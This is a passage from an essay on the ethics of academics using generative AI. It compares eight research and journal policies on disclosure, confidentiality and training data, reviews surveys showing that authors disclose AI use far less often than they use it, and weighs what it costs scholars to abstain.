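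A commenter called NoNayNever denied that advisers' sentences set a precedent, arguing that authors acknowledge borrowed objections and examples but never borrowed sentences, probably because they know that taking them is a little improper. NoNayNever also thought that answering objections is part of defending a thesis, so an author who has AI do it is handing over work that readers expect her to do. Wallace replied that he suggests wordings to his students all the time and considers it part of his job.

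Weatherson is right about small changes, and Portmore came to hold a similar view. After *Ethics* adopted its policy, Portmore wrote at Daily Nous that editing one's own sentences with ChatGPT, even without acknowledgement, is no more dishonest than using a thesaurus. He still wanted Easwaran to disclose that Claude had written the code for the diagrams in a recent paper. Easwaran didn't mind disclosing this, but he had copied code for tables from a website for years without thinking of it as plagiarism.

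The comparison with advisers works less well for larger contributions. Readers know roughly how much an adviser helps, since she has other students and limited time. "Thanks to ChatGPT" could mean that it corrected the punctuation or that it wrote the argument. That is a good reason to be more specific about AI, even if help from AI is no worse than help from a person.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed conditions for acceptable use that don't rely on an analogy. According to the University of Oxford's *New ethical framework to help navigate use of AI in academic research*, their conditions require people to check the text and guarantee its accuracy, contribute substantially to the work, and openly acknowledge how they used the model. They also supply a template for the acknowledgement.

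These conditions describe competent and honest writing, which isn't enough to make a use of AI permissible. The historian could meet them all and still have breached the confidentiality of a living woman's medical history. It is also debatable whether a substantial human contribution is always necessary. When Goldstein published an article that Claude had mostly written, the journal knew. If an author checks every claim and hides nothing, it is hard to say who is wronged by the lack of human work, unless the author gets a job or a prize because of the article.

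### Eight sets of rules

Most scholars learn what they may do with AI from a journal, a funder or an employer. The eight documents compared here are mostly European:

- The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, are advice for researchers, their institutions and funders.
- The European Code is older and more general, but many national and local rules build on it.
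- The policy of *Ethics* covers authors, editors and referees.
- COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, advises journals. Its 2023 statement, *Authorship and AI tools*, holds that AI can't be an author and that authors must disclose how they used it.
- ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) sets rules for people who review applications to the European Research Council.
- The Humboldt Foundation's *The use of generative AI* (2025) covers applicants for the German foundation's fellowships.
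- CoNRS Section 2's *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026) comes from a committee that recruits and evaluates researchers for the CNRS, the French national research organisation.
- The philosophy department at Edinburgh bans AI in students' assessed work, as reported in Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?*

In the table, "no" means that the matter is not among the document's main principles or rules.

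| Rules | Disclosure | Responsibility | Confidentiality | Participants' or other personal data | Origin of training data | Data workers | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, for substantial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a matter of credit | No | Yes, in the May 2026 version |
| European Code (ALLEA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | In general terms |
| *Ethics* (Daily Nous) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only as a matter of credit | No | No |
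| COPE | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| ERC, for reviewers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Humboldt Foundation, for applicants | Not required | In general terms | No | No | No | No | No |
| CoNRS Section 2 | Encouraged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a matter of credit | Asks what "human" cost is acceptable | Asks what cost is acceptable |
| Edinburgh philosophy (Daily Nous), for students | Not applicable, since AI is banned | Students must do the work themselves | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

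Four of the eight documents address a harm from making or running the tools, but the European Code does so only through a general call to respect the environment. Only Edinburgh objects to how developers got their training data. None mentions data workers, though the French committee's question about human cost could include them.

The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed. According to the Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated* (2026), the October version adds guidance on agents and says more about peer review and funding proposals. Three of its four key principles are accountability, confidentiality and transparency. The other is that researchers should always consider whether AI is "the right and best tool for a particular task". This more naturally concerns whether the tool suits the job, though someone could also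 read it as the condition for permissible use.

The European Commission's previous version, from May, called for researchers to limit the environmental impact by choosing a suitable tool and prompting it efficiently, and for institutions to track that impact. It warned that a model's output may rest on someone else's results and need a citation, but didn't suggest asking whether the developer had been entitled to use those results. A historian who followed it would not share details of the family's hidden illness with an outside company unless she had consent or another legal basis, and would disclose the transcription if it shaped her findings. Nothing in it would lead her to consider the novelists or the raters.

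The European Code might cover the raters, since it requires due regard for the health, safety and welfare of collaborators and "others connected with their research". The drafters can hardly have had chatbot raters in mind, but people who make a scholar's tools are in some sense connected with her research. ALLEA plans the next revision for 2028 and has listed AI as a topic, so it could settle the point then.

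Four of Edinburgh's nine reasons for its ban are about learning. For example, the department compares using AI to sending a robot to the gym. But it also calls AI piracy, because developers trained models on texts without their writers' consent, and says that students who add their own prompts and documents collude in that piracy. By that reasoning, a lecturer who uses the same chatbot for her next article also colludes, yet the policy covers only students. Either staff should abstain too, or the department regards piracy as a minor reason for a ban it would want anyway.

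Derek Baker similarly argued that several of the reasons would also rule out Microsoft's grammar checker, which the policy allows. Patrick Lin suggested that the department may have exempted ordinary grammar checkers just to avoid upsetting standard practice. That rule is workable, but students who read the reasons may wonder how seriously to take them.

Guidance at other universities may differ a good deal. In *The ethical foundations of university advice to students*, Wilson (2025) examined what twelve universities in the UK and other English-speaking countries told students, and concluded that the advice was largely Kantian. He used an AI system to code the documents for ideas such as duty and respect for persons, then reviewed them by hand. But almost any rule against cheating or exposing private data fits those ideas, so his result is weak evidence of whether the universities had thought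 about people outside them. A Kantian who took respect for persons seriously would have to ask about data workers, as Sticker does.

### What a rule can and can't settle

Funders make rules about what they can control. The ERC can tell a reviewer not to upload a proposal, but it has no way to inspect payslips in Nairobi. The lack of rules about wages in these documents is therefore weak evidence that research bodies think data workers don't matter, and it doesn't give scholars permission to ignore how those workers are paid.

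Rules can still make an otherwise harmless act wrong. The ERC doesn't let a reviewer have a model summarise a proposal instead of reading it, even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and nothing leaks. A reviewer who accepts the job on those terms and then uses a model this way breaks an agreement, even if she disagrees with the rule.

Research rules can also change what counts as honest. The Humboldt Foundation doesn't require applicants to declare AI use, which it compares to using word processing and machine translation. Section 2 of CoNRS, a French committee, wants candidates to disclose AI use even if they used it only to improve the writing. An applicant who uses AI without saying so misleads nobody at the foundation, but may mislead the committee, whose members have reason to expect a statement.

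The foundation's leniency depends partly on tests in which AI systems couldn't produce a convincing application on their own. It reported those results in December 2025, and the models have improved so much since then that it should repeat the tests. As another safeguard, it asks the applicant's host how the two met and how the proposal came about. This check will probably stay useful longer than any judgement about what AI can't write.

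Editors are getting stricter about concealed AI use. The European Code already lists hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice. Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* reports that undisclosed AI use is now a form of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper. The medical editors' committee also added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

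### How many scholars use AI, and how many admit it

Three surveys by publishers in 2025 gave very different figures for how many researchers use AI. Nature asked roughly 5,000 people whether they had used it for particular tasks in writing and reviewing papers. About 28% had used it to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, while about 65% hadn't used it for any of the listed tasks. Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers and found that 58% used AI tools in their work. In Wiley's survey of 2,430 researchers, 84% used AI, but 62% used it for research and publication.

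Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email to the dean would presumably count as a user for Wiley but not for Nature. People who answer surveys about AI may also use it more, or dislike it more, than people who don't. Only about 9% of ICML's reviewers answered its survey, for example. The publishers' figures are also at least a year old, and usage has probably gone up since.

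More than 90% of the researchers Nature surveyed thought it acceptable to edit or translate one's own paper with AI. This result is useful to an editor who wants a rule that people will follow. But it doesn't make the practice right, just as downloading pirated papers isn't right merely because 88% of Science's readers saw nothing wrong with it.

The main results of these surveys don't show how many researchers avoid AI because of its training data or the raters' wages. Some do, since 419 qualitative researchers signed a rejection of generative AI that mentioned exploited workers, but the signatures don't show what share of scholars agree. The evidence about students is mixed. Wilson cites a study of 475 students at two Chinese universities in which 61% raised ethical concerns, which could have been about plagiarism or labour. He also cites a study at a British university where students worried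 about plagiarism but showed little concern about exploited workers or sustainability, even when the researchers brought these up.

A better questionnaire would ask non-users for their main reason and include these among the answers. The results would show anyone organising a boycott how many people might join. They would not show whether a reason is a good one, because the raters' pay would be just as low if only 2% of scholars abstained over it.

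Scholars use AI much more often than they disclose it. In a 2025 study of 5,114 journals, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that 70% had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. Signs of AI writing increased about as fast in those journals as in the others. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI.

Many of the other authors had nothing to disclose, or had only used AI to correct their grammar. But 8% of the researchers in Nature's survey had used AI to write a first draft. If the same proportion of the papers had been drafted that way, there would be 6,000 of them, and even if all 76 disclosures came from that group, only about one in eighty would have included a disclosure. This estimate is very rough, because the 8% describes researchers in 2025 and not papers since 2023, but the true number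 of AI-drafted papers would have to be many times smaller for disclosure to be normal.

### Why an honest author might say nothing

Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that incentives discourage authors from disclosing AI help. A disclosure stays with an article permanently, and reviewers may dismiss the work as "AI slop" whatever its merits. Authors don't know in advance which articles will matter, but they have more to lose by disclosing AI help in those that seem important. Loi therefore expects them to say least about AI in the papers where readers most need to know.

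He thinks this can happen without anyone deciding to lie:

- **Loose definitions.** Nobody has fixed what "substantial assistance" means, and a worried author will choose the reading that requires less.
- **Forgetting the early stages.** An author who developed an argument in conversation with a model and then rewrote every sentence may remember mainly the rewriting.
- **A convenient comparison.** "I didn't just accept what ChatGPT suggested" may be true, but it compares the author with a lazier user and not with someone who worked alone.
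- **Vagueness.** "AI tools were consulted during drafting" satisfies most journals and tells readers almost nothing.

Loi offers these as plausible mechanisms and has no data on how often they operate, but there is some evidence for the penalty itself. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), cited in the European Commission's May guidelines, readers gave essays and stories lower marks on average when they learned that AI had helped, especially if it had supplied new content. Scholars reviewing research might behave differently, but the Commission was worried enough to ask universities and funders to make disclosure safe.

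As a remedy, Loi proposes a journal that doesn't count towards jobs or tenure and requires authors to document everything. Reviewers would test whether an author's prompts contained enough thought to produce the argument. He wrote his own article with a great deal of AI help and supplied the records. But he recognises that a journal outside the prestige system may become marginal, and few young scholars can risk putting their best work there.

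Asking everyone for a statement seems more practical. CoNRS Section 2 encourages all candidates to describe whether and how they used AI, with more detail the more it mattered to the research. Reviewers may still look down on AI, but if nearly every file contains such a statement, an honest one no longer attracts special attention. In the committee's examples, generating proof arguments or interpreting results needs a detailed account, while translating material or finding sources needs only a short declaration. These examples leave less room for the loose definitions Loi describes.

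An unusual objection to disclosure is that it gives AI companies free publicity. Yates (2026), in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, complains that naming ChatGPT or Claude in a methods section helps to sell the product, and that headlines then credit the discovery to AI. Yates, a composer, published a paper on theoretical physics without declaring that he had used AI, and he says the journal's submission form had no field for it. He is right that researchers should get the credit for their work. But papers have long named the makers of microscopes and reagents, and readers need the name of the model for the same reason. An author can give it in the methods section without praising the product.

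### What it costs to abstain

Scholars who refuse to use AI have nothing to hide, but they may fall behind. In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, Rincon (2026), who writes about astrophysics, begged tenured researchers to stop using generative AI. He published the letter on 8 October, the day after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. He saw the release as marketing, meant to convince academics that they could not stay in the competition without the company's tools. Several younger colleagues had told him they felt sick about AI taking over their departments, while older ones had said that refusing it would be like refusing to use a computer.

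Rincon compares heavy users of AI to doped athletes, who damage their health to get results. The comparison is more useful for explaining the pressure on everyone else, because an athlete who dopes makes it harder for others to win without drugs. If the historian saves 1,700 hours by uploading her letters, a rival for the same job who transcribes a similar collection by hand falls most of a year behind. The rival's complaint differs from the others in this case because he neither helped to make the tool nor appears in the letters.

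His complaint doesn't show that she wrongs him. Unlike doping, which produces little except a faster time, the historian's work produces a book others can read. Scholars also have advantages over one another from a private income or from growing up speaking Yiddish, and nobody thinks they should give these up. But hiring committees can choose how much speed counts, and they have good reason to count it less if it now depends on whether a candidate had moral objections to an AI product.

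Rincon was wise to address people with tenure. A tenured professor who gives up AI may publish less without harming her career, while a doctoral student who does the same may lose hers. If the objections to a tool should be weighed against the harm of doing without it, the professor has a stronger obligation to give it up. Professors' habits also affect what departments expect of students.

Rincon's letter is less convincing in calling AI's performance mediocre, because OpenAI had by then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. Yates, writing three days before Rincon, instead took results like this as a reason for researchers to use the tools safely on as many problems as possible, and pointed out that solving medical problems could save lives.

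The amount of knowledge lost when a scholar refuses to use AI depends on who else is working on the problem. If hundreds of mathematicians are using AI on a famous conjecture, one who abstains will hardly delay the proof. This applies the earlier argument about making no difference to benefits instead of harms. But if the historian leaves the letters alone, perhaps nobody will ever read them. Yates's argument is therefore stronger for neglected archives and rare diseases than for famous problems. It also supports finding a method that avoids the objections, since hiring a Yiddish reader would get the letters read too.

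CoNRS Section 2 has done more than most bodies to protect people who abstain. It will neither penalise nor encourage the use of generative AI, just as it respects researchers who travel less for environmental reasons. Its members also voted unanimously never to use such tools in their own committee work, including the one the CNRS provides. Because the CNRS judges candidates on a few works they choose themselves, publishing slowly is less of a disadvantage than in a system that counts papers. The committee could go further by saying how it will compare a candidate who transcribed an archive by hand with one who used a model, since both may submit a single book but the first will have needed a year longer.
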